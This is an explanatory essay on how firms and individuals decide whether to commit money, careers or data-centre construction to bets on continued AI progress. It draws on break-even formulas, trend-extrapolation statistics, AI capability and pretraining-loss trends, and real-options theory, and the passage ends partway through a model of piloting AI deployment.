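# How individuals and firms commit resources to bets on continued rapid AI progress

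## What it means to act on a forecast instead of stating it

Many people forecast how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will improve, and some act on their forecasts by buying shares, changing jobs, or building the large computing sites that AI needs. Acting on a forecast, unlike stating one, usually involves a commitment, meaning a use of money, time or position that cannot be fully recovered if the forecast proves wrong. Two people who expect the same future can sensibly do opposite things about it, so explaining how people get from a forecast to a commitment requires decision theory and finance as much as computer science.

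Suppose two firms both give a 60% chance that rapid AI progress continues for the next few years. The first would have to buy expensive equipment with no other use, and would gain $1 billion if progress continues but lose $4 billion if it stalls. The second can enter cheaply, and would gain $4 billion if progress continues but lose $1 billion if it stalls. Only the second firm invests, and both decisions are sound given these payoffs.

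Write p for the probability that progress continues, G for the gain if it does and L for the loss if it does not, both measured against staying out. Investing then has an expected value of

pG − (1 − p)L

which is positive whenever p is greater than L/(L + G). That ratio is the break-even probability. For the first firm it is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, and at 60% the investment would lose $1 billion on average. For the second it is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, and the same 60% yields an average gain of $2 billion.

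Pauker and Kassirer published this formula in 1975 as a rule for treating patients whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. This is the same expression with B in place of G and H in place of L. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example that doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want near-certainty before they start chemotherapy. Weather forecasters use a similar measure called the cost-loss ratio, which is the cost of taking precautions divided by the loss they prevent. *Predictability and economic value* shows that the same forecasting system is worth different amounts to users with different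 ratios.

### What goes into p, L and G

The formula is easy to apply, but its inputs are harder to choose, starting with L and G. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that technology firms may be spending because falling behind a competitor that reaches transformative AI first would be catastrophic. Suppose the first firm above would lose $9 billion if progress continued and it had not invested. Its gain from investing then rises from $1 billion to $10 billion, because it also avoids that loss. Its break-even probability drops from 80% to 4/14, about 29%, so it invests even though its forecast has not changed.

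The probability p must refer to the event that pays off, which often requires more than technical progress. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the AI developer that makes the Claude models. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reports that he said in February 2026 that AI could amount to a "country of geniuses" in a data centre within one or two years. He was much less sure when the revenue would follow, and suggested one or two years after that, or possibly five. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year. He said that if the company bought computing capacity for 2027 on the assumption that this would continue, fivefold growth would bankrupt it. Amodei was therefore buying less capacity than some of his competitors, even though he was very confident about the technology. He has a reason to present his own restraint as prudence, and he accused unnamed rivals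 of "YOLOing", but his reasoning holds regardless, because L is very large for a firm that would not survive being wrong.

Whether a bet is worth making also depends on the size of the possible gains and losses. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, describes a trader who predicts that the market will rise but holds a position that profits if it falls. This is consistent if, for example, the market has an 80% chance of rising by 1% and a 20% chance of falling by 10%. It will probably rise, but the average result is a fall of 1.2%. Venture capital has the opposite pattern, with a small chance of a very large gain. An investor can therefore think AI progress will most likely slow and still bet on it continuing.

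The formula also assumes that the choice is now or never. If a firm could wait until next year, committing today means giving up the chance to learn more first, so its actual threshold is higher.

### What an action reveals

Someone who knows both firms' L and G can infer from the second firm's investment that its p was above 20%. The first firm's refusal shows only that its p was below 80%. The first firm could therefore be the more optimistic one. If its forecast was 75% and the second firm's was 25%, the first would still refuse and the second would still invest.

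Economists faced this problem long before AI. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) discusses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as a sign that people value fairness. Manski considers six hypothetical types of proposer, who are either selfish or fair-minded and hold one of three sets of beliefs about which offers the other player will accept. Four of the six types offer exactly half, but two of those four are selfish and expect the other player to reject anything less. An observer who sees only the offer therefore cannot tell whether it came from fairness or caution.

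An implied belief is an expectation that an observer uses a model to infer from an action or a price, and Manski's example shows how much the observer has to assume. The observer can't simply assume that everyone applies the break-even formula. Doctors evidently don't, since Djulbegovic and colleagues report that its thresholds have typically looked implausibly different from the ones seen in practice. Manski proposes asking people for their probabilities and studying the answers together with their choices.

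### From a survey answer to a data centre

The ways of putting a forecast on record differ in what an error costs and in how easily the forecaster can back out.

| Form | What is lost if the forecast is wrong | How reversible the step is |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid survey answer | Nothing | Completely |
| Public prediction | Some reputation | The forecaster can revise it, at some cost in credibility |
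| Scored forecast | Points and rank | Open to updating until the question closes; past scores remain |
| Wager | The stake | Usually not at all until it settles |
| Portfolio | The fall in the value of the holdings | Listed shares sell within seconds, at the new price |
| Career | Years of work, and the pay or training given up for it | A new job is possible; the years are gone |
| Data centre | Up to tens of billions of dollars | Later phases can be cancelled; finished buildings stay where they are |

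Bets lower in the table generally put more at stake, but they aren't always harder to reverse. A saver with half her wealth in AI shares has far more at risk than someone with a $100 wager, yet she can get out of her bet much sooner.

Public predictions are less firm than they look because forecasters can easily revise them. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his own estimate for human-level AI from about 2027 to about 2030. Sarma and colleagues rightly call such revisions healthy, but a builder who had already poured concrete based on the earlier date could not have changed plans as cheaply. Forecasters are held to a stricter standard when their predictions are scored against outcomes. The forecasting site Metaculus has a good record on settled questions, but most of those are short-term, and that record does not guarantee accuracy about something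 as unprecedented as transformative AI.

An AI data centre, at the bottom of the table, is hard to resell when demand disappoints, because the likely buyers face the same weak demand. Stopping construction partway is easier. The developer Crusoe cut its planned Goodnight site in Texas from seven buildings to as few as three or four, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

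### Why words and actions diverge

People often lose nothing by stating a wrong forecast. Sarma and colleagues note that a change of wording can shift survey estimates for the same milestone by ten to fifteen years. Such a shift does not hurt the respondents, but a firm that had scheduled construction around the estimate would lose a great deal.

Some speakers also gain from being believed. A chief executive raising capital gets it more cheaply if investors share her optimism, whether or not she is sincere. Sarma and colleagues observe that the firms making the largest investments often make the boldest claims about timing. Treating the claims and the spending as independent evidence is therefore probably double-counting.

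Risk aversion raises the probability a firm needs before it will bet. A firm that stands to gain or lose the same amount breaks even at 50%, so a 60% forecast should be enough. If its owners feel a loss twice as keenly as an equal gain, the threshold rises to 2/(2 + 1), or 67%, and they decline. Djulbegovic and colleagues include a similar weight in their medical formula to account for patients who mind the harms of a treatment more than those of the disease.

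People may also fail to act on a forecast because they lack money, which others tend to forget when they accuse them of not meaning what they say. A graduate student who is 90% sure of rapid progress but has little money cannot invest much in it, and if she borrows, her bet depends as much on the lender's forecast as on her own.

The last reason is particular to forecasts of enormous change. Money may matter less in the future where the forecast comes true. The forum post *Should you announce your bets publicly?* discusses a twenty-year bet on exceptional economic growth. Someone who bets against growth collects in the poorer future, where an extra dollar is worth more, and may therefore accept odds that lose money on average. For the same reason, someone who bets on growth needs better odds. Risking $1 to win $4 normally breaks even at a 20% chance of winning, but if a dollar in the boom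 is worth only a quarter of a dollar today, the $4 counts as $1 and the threshold rises to 50%. A person who thinks the boom is 40% likely would turn the bet down, and would look like a sceptic for doing so. If the forecast is of human extinction, no odds would make it worth betting on.

### Bets and hedges

Strictly speaking, a bet is a position that someone takes because they think an event is more likely than the odds or the price suggest. A hedge is a position that pays off if an event happens that would otherwise leave its holder worse off, and the holder may think that event quite unlikely. Buying shares in AI companies can be either. An investor who buys them because she thinks the market underrates them is betting, while a translator who buys them because better AI would cut his income is hedging.

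*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models the translator's position. AI agents built the model and wrote it up from Chen's outline. In it, a sudden jump in AI raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share, leaving the household 25% poorer, while dividends on AI shares more than triple. Households will pay extra for an asset that does well when they do badly, so AI shares trade at roughly twice the price-to-dividend ratio of other shares, even though the jump has only a 1% chance of happening in each period. The exact multiple depends on the chosen parameters, but an observer who read those prices as a plain forecast would conclude that investors thought the jump was much more likely than 1%.

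Even an explicit bet can be a hedge. Stephen Hawking bet against the existence of black holes, and a comment on the forum post *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* explains that he would at least have won the bet if his life's work had turned out to concern something that does not exist. The post quotes the economist Noah Smith, who says that the risk of any bet depends mainly on how it relates to everything else its owner has. In *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*, the economist Bryan Caplan replied that if portfolios were so revealing, Smith should be able to tell what a random person believes from their holdings. Caplan has a point, since many savers hold whatever their pension plan chose for them. But his reply shows only that portfolios are hard to read, and does not refute Smith's point about bets.

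### Compute, data centres and who is committing

Most large commitments to AI are purchases of compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. It comes mostly from specialised chips. Epoch AI calculates that a 2024 iPad Pro would need several hundred thousand years to do the computation used to train Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of these chips, with the power supply and cooling to keep them running. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will cost about $32 billion to build and equip, require a few thousand construction workers, and use as much electricity as the city of Seattle.

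It will also need about two years to build, which is fairly typical. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates a delay of close to zero for renting a modest number of chips, about half a year for buying tens of thousands, one to two years for a new data centre, and four to five years for a new factory to make the chips. A data centre is slow to build because several of the steps have to happen in order. The builder needs land, permits and a source of power before the building is much use, and once the roof is on, fitting out the interior, installing the racks of chips and connecting the network typically takes another 150 days. Power often causes the longest delay. Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center* puts the average American wait for a grid connection at four years, so developers in a hurry generate their own electricity,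 as Abilene does at first with natural gas. xAI once finished a site in 122 days after hearing that it would take two years. Delays are also common. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reported in July that as much as half of the year's planned capacity could arrive late.

The biggest buyers are the hyperscalers, the few companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, that own and run very large cloud data centres. A single hyperscaler's capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips, can exceed $100 billion a year. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic reserve capacity, often years ahead, and pay for it out of revenue they mostly do not have yet. Chipmakers, construction firms and lenders supply both groups. Companies that use AI make smaller commitments when they reorganise work around it, as do workers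 when they choose what to train for and savers when they choose which investments to hold. Anyone who orders a data centre at the end of 2026 is relying on a forecast about 2028 and later, when the building has to earn back its cost.

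## How likely a trend in AI progress is to continue

A forecast about 2028 usually starts by extending a line through past measurements. The line gives one value for each year, but the break-even formula requires a probability. A builder therefore has to estimate the chance of trend persistence, meaning that a measured rate of AI progress continues for as long as the commitment depends on it. Even a persistent trend is noisy, so the estimate has to account for both the noise and the risk that the trend breaks.

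### From a line to a probability

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, model progress as a random walk with drift. Let y be the logarithm of a technology's cost. Each year y changes by the drift μ, which stays the same, plus a random shock n with standard deviation K:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

In this model, a technology never catches up after a bad year. It keeps improving at the usual rate from wherever it is, so the shocks add up.

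To forecast τ years ahead, one takes today's value and adds τ times the average yearly change over the last m years. New shocks contribute a variance of K² for each year ahead, or K²τ in total. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, because it comes from only m years of data, and that mistake grows with every year of the forecast. It contributes K²τ²/m. The variance of the forecast error is therefore

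K²(τ + τ²/m)

For a forecast two years ahead, four years of data give K²(2 + 4/4) = 3K², and twenty years of data give K²(2 + 4/20) = 2.2K², a reduction of about 27%. For a forecast ten years ahead, the same extra data reduce the figure by about 57%, from 35K² to 15K².

Both calculations assume that the forecaster knows K. If she has to estimate it from the same m years of data, the expected squared error rises by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). For a forecast two years ahead, the error rises from 3K² to 9K² with four years of data, but only from 2.2K² to about 2.5K² with twenty.

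Suppose an index of AI capability has risen by an average of 14 points a year for four years, with a yearly volatility of 4 points, and a project pays off only if the index gains at least 20 points in the next two years. The forecast is a gain of 28 points, with a standard deviation of √3 × 4, or about 7. If the forecaster knows the volatility, the chance of gaining at least 20 points is 88%. If she estimated it from those four years, the appropriate distribution is Student's t, which has fatter tails, and the chance falls to 83%.

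Farmer and Lafond tested the model by using only the data available up to a past year to forecast later costs, then comparing the forecasts with the actual costs. They made more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, up to twenty years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as predicted, apparently because the effects of a good or bad year tend to carry into the next. Doubling the variance in the example lowers the 83% to about 76%.

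The same data give two reasons for caution about AI. Technologies that improved faster were also more volatile, so a steep trend is not an especially safe bet. The study also excluded 13 of its initial 66 technologies because their costs had not clearly fallen. One of them, nuclear electricity, had become more expensive. Excluding them was reasonable in a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to leave out, so the test probably makes extrapolation look more reliable than it was.

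### When a trend breaks

The drift in the random walk never changes, so a forecaster has to add the chance of a break separately. The simplest way is to assume a constant probability each year that the trend ends, called a hazard. With a hazard of 15%, the trend survives τ years with probability 0.85^τ.

| Assumed hazard | Two years | Five years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% every year | 72% | 44% | 20% |
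| Unknown, after four years without a break | 71% | 50% | 33% |
| 10% for two years, then 25% | 81% | 34% | 8% |

The longer an asset's life, the longer its buyer needs the trend to continue. If a trend has a 15% chance of ending each year, a company that rents chips for one year relies on a trend that is 85% likely to last that long. A developer who builds for two years and then needs three good years to earn back the cost relies on the trend lasting five years, which is only 44% likely.

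Nobody knows the true hazard for AI, and 15% is only an illustration. The middle row uses Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every yearly chance of a break as equally likely. After n years without a break, the chance of k more such years is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). Measures of general AI capability go back almost four years without a lasting slowdown, which gives 5/7 for the next two. The rule is crude, but it illustrates why uncertainty about the hazard should raise the probability we assign to a trend lasting a long time: the hazard might be low.

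A project can still succeed if the trend breaks. If the trend has a 72% chance of lasting, and the index has an 83% chance of gaining its 20 points if the trend lasts and a 20% chance if it breaks, the overall chance is 0.72 × 83% + 0.28 × 20%, or about 65%. Forecasters who have already doubled the variance should add only the risks specific to AI. The 53 technologies also had breaks, and the measured errors include them, so adding a general risk of breaks would count it twice.

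### What the AI record shows

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Models without this ability had been improving by 6 points a year.

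The index's trend has therefore already broken once, upward. Epoch AI's line for the older models, extended to June 2026, reaches about 144, but the actual record that month was 162. A forecast based on the old trend would have been too low by more than a year's progress at the new rate.

At the start of September 2026, the record was still the one set in June, almost three points below Epoch AI's new trend line, and progress could have seemed to be stalling. The line implied that a record set in mid-November would be 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to about 174. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2, which *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November placed at 174, five points above the previous high. If the trend is unchanged, a score at least that high should occur about one time in twenty, so it is only weak evidence that the trend has steepened again. Epoch AI also recalculates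 old scores as new results arrive. Gemini 3 Pro went from 154.0 in an earlier Epoch AI analysis to 153.1 in the September data, and a shift of that size would determine whether Fable 5.2 was inside the interval.

It is less clear how general the 2024 speed-up was. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight types of curve to four measures of capability, using only the early data each time, and scores them on how well they predict the following six months. On three of the measures, a pair of straight lines predicted best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the others. Several curves that steepen continuously did nearly as well, so the data do not establish the growth rate. On the fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts at a programming problem and no outside tools, a single straight line predicted best. The three measures that sped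 up consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where software can check answers, which makes models easier to train. A firm that plans to use AI for negotiation or nursing therefore has much less evidence from which to extrapolate.

The speed-up also came at different times for different developers. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models began improving roughly twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. On this reading, each company had a single jump, possibly from the same training method, so the second jump isn't evidence that overall progress keeps accelerating, and another jump would need a new cause.

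### The break of 2026

The curve for another measure, pretraining loss, has bent much more sharply. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and assigns a probability to the fourth, and the loss for that word is the negative logarithm of this probability. The average over a large body of text is the model's loss, also called log-perplexity.

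In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's losses for 13 models, all measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these losses for METR, a research group that tests AI models. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gives to the correct next piece of text therefore used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

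Whether that pace will last depends on its cause. In the forum post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and then applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power at once. If so, part of the 2026 pace was catching up, and the average since GPT-4 would be a safer guide. On METR's slopes, that average is around 0.05 a year, a third of the recent rate. If AI systems are instead speeding up research, the steeper line could continue or steepen further. A few months of data from one company are not enough to tell which explanation is right, though gw's has the advantage of not assuming a new cause of progress.

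The measurement has weaknesses too. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, and that OpenAI concedes its code sample is small. The blogger doubts that this explains the bend, and is probably right given the bend's size. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls, but he stresses that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models are rewarded for successfully solving problems and writing code.

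That omission matters to anyone choosing a trend to bet on. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, while the company's ECI score rose from 126 to 153. People who thought in 2025 that pretraining had stalled had a point about most of OpenAI's released models, but they would have lost money betting against AI capability because the gains were coming from the stage after pretraining.

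### How past forecasts have done

Few long-range AI forecasts have come due, so nobody can say with much confidence how accurate experts or crowds are over the five or ten years that matter to a builder. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of settled forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Forecasters have also revised their predictions substantially. Between two rounds of a survey of AI researchers held a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Metaculus forecasts for general AI have gone from about fifty years away to about five.

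If forecasters use their information well, their revisions should average zero over time, since their forecasts would already include any foreseeable change. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that forecasters adjusted too slowly at first or overreacted later. Sarma and colleagues think the evidence is stronger because forecasts from surveys, crowds and models based on computing power have all shifted in the same direction. This agreement is less persuasive because the forecasters all watch the same product launches and read each other's work.

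Experts in other fields have been too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three. They list herding and vested interests among the reasons to be wary of expert opinion, and both apply to AI. An investor therefore can't correct for past pessimism just by making every predicted date earlier, especially when the forecast comes from someone selling the equipment.

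### Capability, cost and revenue

Most commitments depend on more than one trend continuing. Capability is what the best models can do, cost is the price of getting a given level of work from them, and revenue is what customers pay for that work. A company that plans to automate its accounts needs capability to rise and cost to fall. A data centre owner needs revenue, and could lose money from a rapid fall in cost if newer chips undercut the ones already installed. Amodei was cautious about buying capacity because he was unsure when revenue would arrive, though he had few doubts about capability.

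Suppose the chance of each trend lasting two years is 80% for capability, 70% for cost and 60% for revenue. If the trends are independent, the chance that all three last is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 34%. It is at most 60%, which happens if the capability and cost trends always last when the revenue trend does. If the trends tend to fail separately, it could be as low as 10%. An investment that needs all three trends to last, and breaks even at a 50% chance that they do, is worth making only in the 60% case, even though the forecast for each trend is the same in every case.

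Trends in AI capability, cost and revenue probably reinforce each other in some ways and work against each other in others. Better models attract customers, whose money pays for more research, and this makes the trends hold or fail together. But rapid progress also raises demand for chips and electricity, which pushes up costs, and competition can pass the benefits to users without leaving sellers much revenue. It is easier to estimate the trends in sequence, each conditional on the ones before it. If capability has an 80% chance of staying on trend, cost an 80% chance given that capability does, and revenue a 70% chance given both, the chance that all three stay on trend is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 45%.

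Researchers apparently expect adoption to lag far behind capability. In the survey with a forecast of 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, the forecast for full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. Question wording affects such forecasts, as the ten-to-fifteen-year shifts mentioned earlier show, but it is unlikely to explain all of the 69-year gap.

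### What could slow progress down

Those who extrapolate can point out that capability kept rising when pretraining stalled at OpenAI. Reinforcement learning became the source of gains, and pretraining later recovered. A forecaster who tracks a broad index of capability does not need to know where the next gain will come from. Farmer and Lafond found that long-term trends were fairly consistent even though each technology had its own history, and that breaks in those trends were not common enough to make forecasting useless. But a new source of gains may not appear each time one stalls, and AI's record is much shorter than those of most technologies they studied.

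Electricity is the most visible constraint, given the four-year waits for a grid connection, but so far it has mostly caused delays. If AI progress were delayed by as long as data center construction, a six-month delay would leave the ECI about seven points below trend. That would not end the trend, though it could ruin a firm with debts to repay.

Data may be a harder limit. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of publicly known training methods and public data sets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs by only 3.7. If data has mattered that much, a shortage of good text would be serious. However, the newer data sets were better partly because their makers had become better at extracting and filtering text, and that can continue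 after new text runs low. The models were also tiny by current standards, so these figures may not hold for large ones.

AI progress has depended on rapidly growing investment, so money is one limit on the trend. Under Moore's law, costs fall over time, while under Wright's law they fall as total production accumulates. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tests both on past technologies and finds that their errors usually have the same direction and a similar size, so history gives little help in choosing between them. The difference matters for AI because, if progress follows Wright's law, the companies building AI are sustaining the trend they are betting on with their own spending. A fall in investment would then slow progress, disappoint customers and reduce investment further.

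Some sceptics also suspect that recent records come from using ever more computation on each task, which must stop once a model costs more than the worker it replaces. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes this. If the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles no faster than the length of the tasks they can complete, the cost per hour of work is not rising and the objection is much weaker.

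Demand could fail even if none of these limits applied, because a point on the ECI has no fixed value to a customer. A 14-point gain might open a large new market, or it might only improve answers that people already found good enough.

Most of these limits would take years to have their full effect, and much of the computing capacity due in 2027 and 2028 is already under construction. A hazard that starts low and rises, as in the last row of the table, is therefore more plausible than a constant one. Someone who accepts the figures in that row should be more willing to rent chips for two years than someone who assumes a constant 15%, and less willing to buy anything that needs ten years to pay for itself.

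## When waiting is worth more than committing

A firm that is unsure whether AI progress will last long enough to repay an investment can often wait a year and reconsider. This is one kind of real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to make, expand, delay or abandon an investment. Committing now gives up the right to wait, so a project can be profitable on average and still not be worth starting yet.

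*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800, makes one widget a year forever and has no running costs. A widget sells for $100 this year. From next year the price will be either $150 or $50 for good, with equal probability, and the firm discounts future money at 10% a year. If the firm builds now, it pays $800 for revenue worth $1,100 on average, a profit of $300. If it waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, it has a 50% chance of an $850 profit, and that chance is worth $386 today. The $86 difference is the option value of waiting, which the firm gives up if it builds now.

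The break-even formula gives the same answer if G and L compare building now with waiting, rather than with never building. If the firm must build now or never, building gains $800 if the price rises and loses $200 if it falls, so the firm breaks even at a 20% chance of a rise. But a firm that can wait would build after a rise and make a profit worth $773 today. Building now therefore gains only $27 more than waiting if the price rises, and still loses $200 if it falls. This raises the break-even probability to 200/(200 + 27), or 88%. A firm that is 80% sure of a rise should therefore wait if it can, although it should build if this is its only chance.

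Waiting is better even for a firm that doesn't mind risk. Pindyck points out that the firm should still wait if it could lock in its profit by selling widgets in advance, because a guaranteed $300 is less than the $386 that waiting is worth. The firm should build at once only if the factory costs less than $642, which is when the factory is worth more than about 1.7 times its cost.

### How far value must exceed cost

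News about most projects arrives continuously, not all in one year. McDonald and Siegel's *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986) showed when to invest in that case, and Dixit and Pindyck's book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) gave the first detailed account of the wider theory.

Let V be the value of the finished project and I its cost, which the firm cannot recover. V drifts at a steady average rate but also moves at random, with a yearly standard deviation of σ. The firm picks a trigger value V*, waits until V reaches it, and then invests for a profit of V* − I. Because that day may be far off, a dollar received then is worth only (V/V*)^β today, where β is a number greater than 1. The firm therefore chooses V* to maximise

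(V* − I)(V/V*)^β

A higher trigger brings a larger profit but a later one, which is how Dixit, Pindyck and Sødal (1997), in *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment*, describe the choice. Suppose that β is 2 and that the project is worth exactly its cost today, so that investing now would earn nothing. For each dollar of cost, the right to invest later is worth 22 cents with a trigger of 1.5 times the cost, 25 cents with a trigger of 2, and 22 cents again with a trigger of 3. The best trigger is always

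V*/I = β/(β − 1)

where β is the positive root of

½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0

Here r is the interest rate and δ is the yearly cost of delay, as a share of the project's value. If r and δ are both 4% and σ is 20%, the equation reduces to β(β − 1) = 2, so β is 2 and the project must be worth twice its cost before the firm should invest. If σ is 40%, β falls to about 1.37 and the project must be worth about 3.7 times its cost.

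Pindyck compares δ to the dividend on a share. A firm that has not yet built its data centre misses out on the rent, just as someone who holds an option to buy the share misses out on the dividend. More generally, δ is the return investors require from such a project minus the rate at which they expect V to grow. If they require 10% a year and expect V to grow by 6%, waiting costs the firm 4% a year. If they expected V to grow by the full 10%, waiting would cost nothing, and the firm would never have a reason to stop waiting.

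The cost of delay can matter as much as the uncertainty. With an interest rate of 4%, the project's value must reach these multiples of its cost:

| Yearly cost of delay (δ) | σ = 20% | σ = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 8% | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The bottom row gives the best case for committing early. Suppose a developer thinks computing power is scarce now but will be easier to get in a few years, so the value of a new data centre will fall by 10% a year. If investors require a 10% annual return, δ is 20%, and with modest uncertainty the developer should build as soon as the project is worth slightly more than its cost. A developer who expects demand to keep growing faster than supply has a lower δ and more reason to wait, so the more optimistic developer may build later.

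Opportunities can also disappear suddenly. McDonald and Siegel mention an innovator who delays a product, only for someone else to launch a better or cheaper version. A constant risk of this kind has the same effect as a higher interest rate. If the project has a 10% chance each year of becoming worthless, the base-case threshold falls from 2 to about 1.5.

Greater uncertainty can make a firm's investment opportunities more valuable and still lead it to invest less. Pindyck uses this to explain why oil companies in the mid-1980s paid more than ever for land that might contain oil but spent less on developing it. A company that buys land and power rights for data centres without building anything may be in a similar position. The purchases show that it wants the right to build, which is weaker evidence of optimism than a finished data centre.

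The thresholds are only rough guides for AI projects. They hold only if V follows a particular kind of random walk, and nobody can observe the σ of a business that does not exist yet. Pindyck also warns that if no traded asset moves with the project's value, as may happen with a wholly new product, no theory determines the right discount rate.

### Waiting for better technology

A firm can have good reason to wait even if it is certain about the future. In a half-joking 1999 paper, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, the astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues considered a researcher with a fixed budget and a long calculation to run. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, so a job that takes N months on a computer bought today takes N × 2^(−s/18) months on one bought s months from now.

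If computer speed doubles every 18 months, a month of waiting shortens a job by about one twenty-sixth of its length, since 18/ln 2 is about 26. Waiting therefore saves time only if the job would take more than 26 months. A longer job should start when a new computer could finish it in 26 months. A job that would take 41.2 months today should start after a year and will finish in month 38, about three months sooner than if it had started at once. A job that would take 100 months today should start after 35 months and will finish in month 61.

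*Computational Asteroseismology* cites this rule and describes building a parallel computer to study stars. Processor speeds quadrupled shortly afterwards, and a machine with only 16 of the faster processors could have matched it. *Simulations* (2012) makes a similar calculation but adds that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point, so a researcher who waits for faster computers is also betting that the trend will continue.

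The same problem arises on a larger scale in spaceflight, where the crew of a slow starship may arrive to find that people who left later in a faster one are already there. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, calculated when a crew should leave to arrive as early as possible. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his result that a crew bound for a star six light years away should leave in about 635 years and travel for 145 if growth continues at about 1.4% a year.

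Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, looked at speed records from an 1804 steam locomotive to the Voyager 1 probe and found growth of 4.72% a year, which doubles speed every 15 years. At that rate, a crew facing a 100-year journey should wait 33 years and would arrive after about 55. If the journey already takes less than 21.6 years, the doubling time divided by ln 2, there is no point in waiting. This is the astronomers' rule with a doubling time of 15 years instead of 18 months. The assumed growth rate largely determines whether the wait lasts decades or centuries. Kennedy himself thought it irrational to stay at home for fear that later technology would make the trip pointless, because growth might change and make it better to leave earlier.

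A reader of the blog Centauri Dreams raised two objections to waiting. In 1982 he ran a calculation for a year on a $100,000 machine, and by the time of his comment a $400 home computer could have done it in under two hours. But if he had waited, he would have missed what he learned from writing and testing the program. He also argued that if everyone waited, the sales that pay for better computers would collapse. The second objection matters to a hyperscaler, whose spending helps sustain the trend, but it gives a small buyer no reason to hurry.

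A business also differs from a calculation in that it can earn money along the way. A calculation is useless until it finishes, so only the finishing date matters. A customer service system that works moderately well saves money this year, even if a much better one will be available next year.

### Deploying, piloting and waiting

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models how companies adopt AI, taking into account both current earnings and learning. A company can deploy fully, wait, or run a pilot, which is a small trial it can abandon, meant to build knowledge before full deployment. The model is theoretical and its numbers are illustrative. Tewari works for Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm that specialises in AI and business software. His employer matters mainly for what he chose to include in the model or leave out, since anyone can check his algebra.

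AI has quality m₀ today and will have quality M at a second date, when the company learns M. The company has capability k₀ today, which includes usable data and trained staff. With capability k and AI of quality m, it earns k × m in each period. Full deployment costs I, which the company cannot recover.

- If the company deploys now, it earns k₀m₀ − I at once. Its capability then rises by d because it learns from using the system, but the system captures only a share ρ of the improvement in AI. At the second date it earns (k₀ + d)[m₀ + ρ(M − m₀)].
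- If it waits, it earns nothing now. At the second date it deploys if k₀M is greater than I, and earns the difference.
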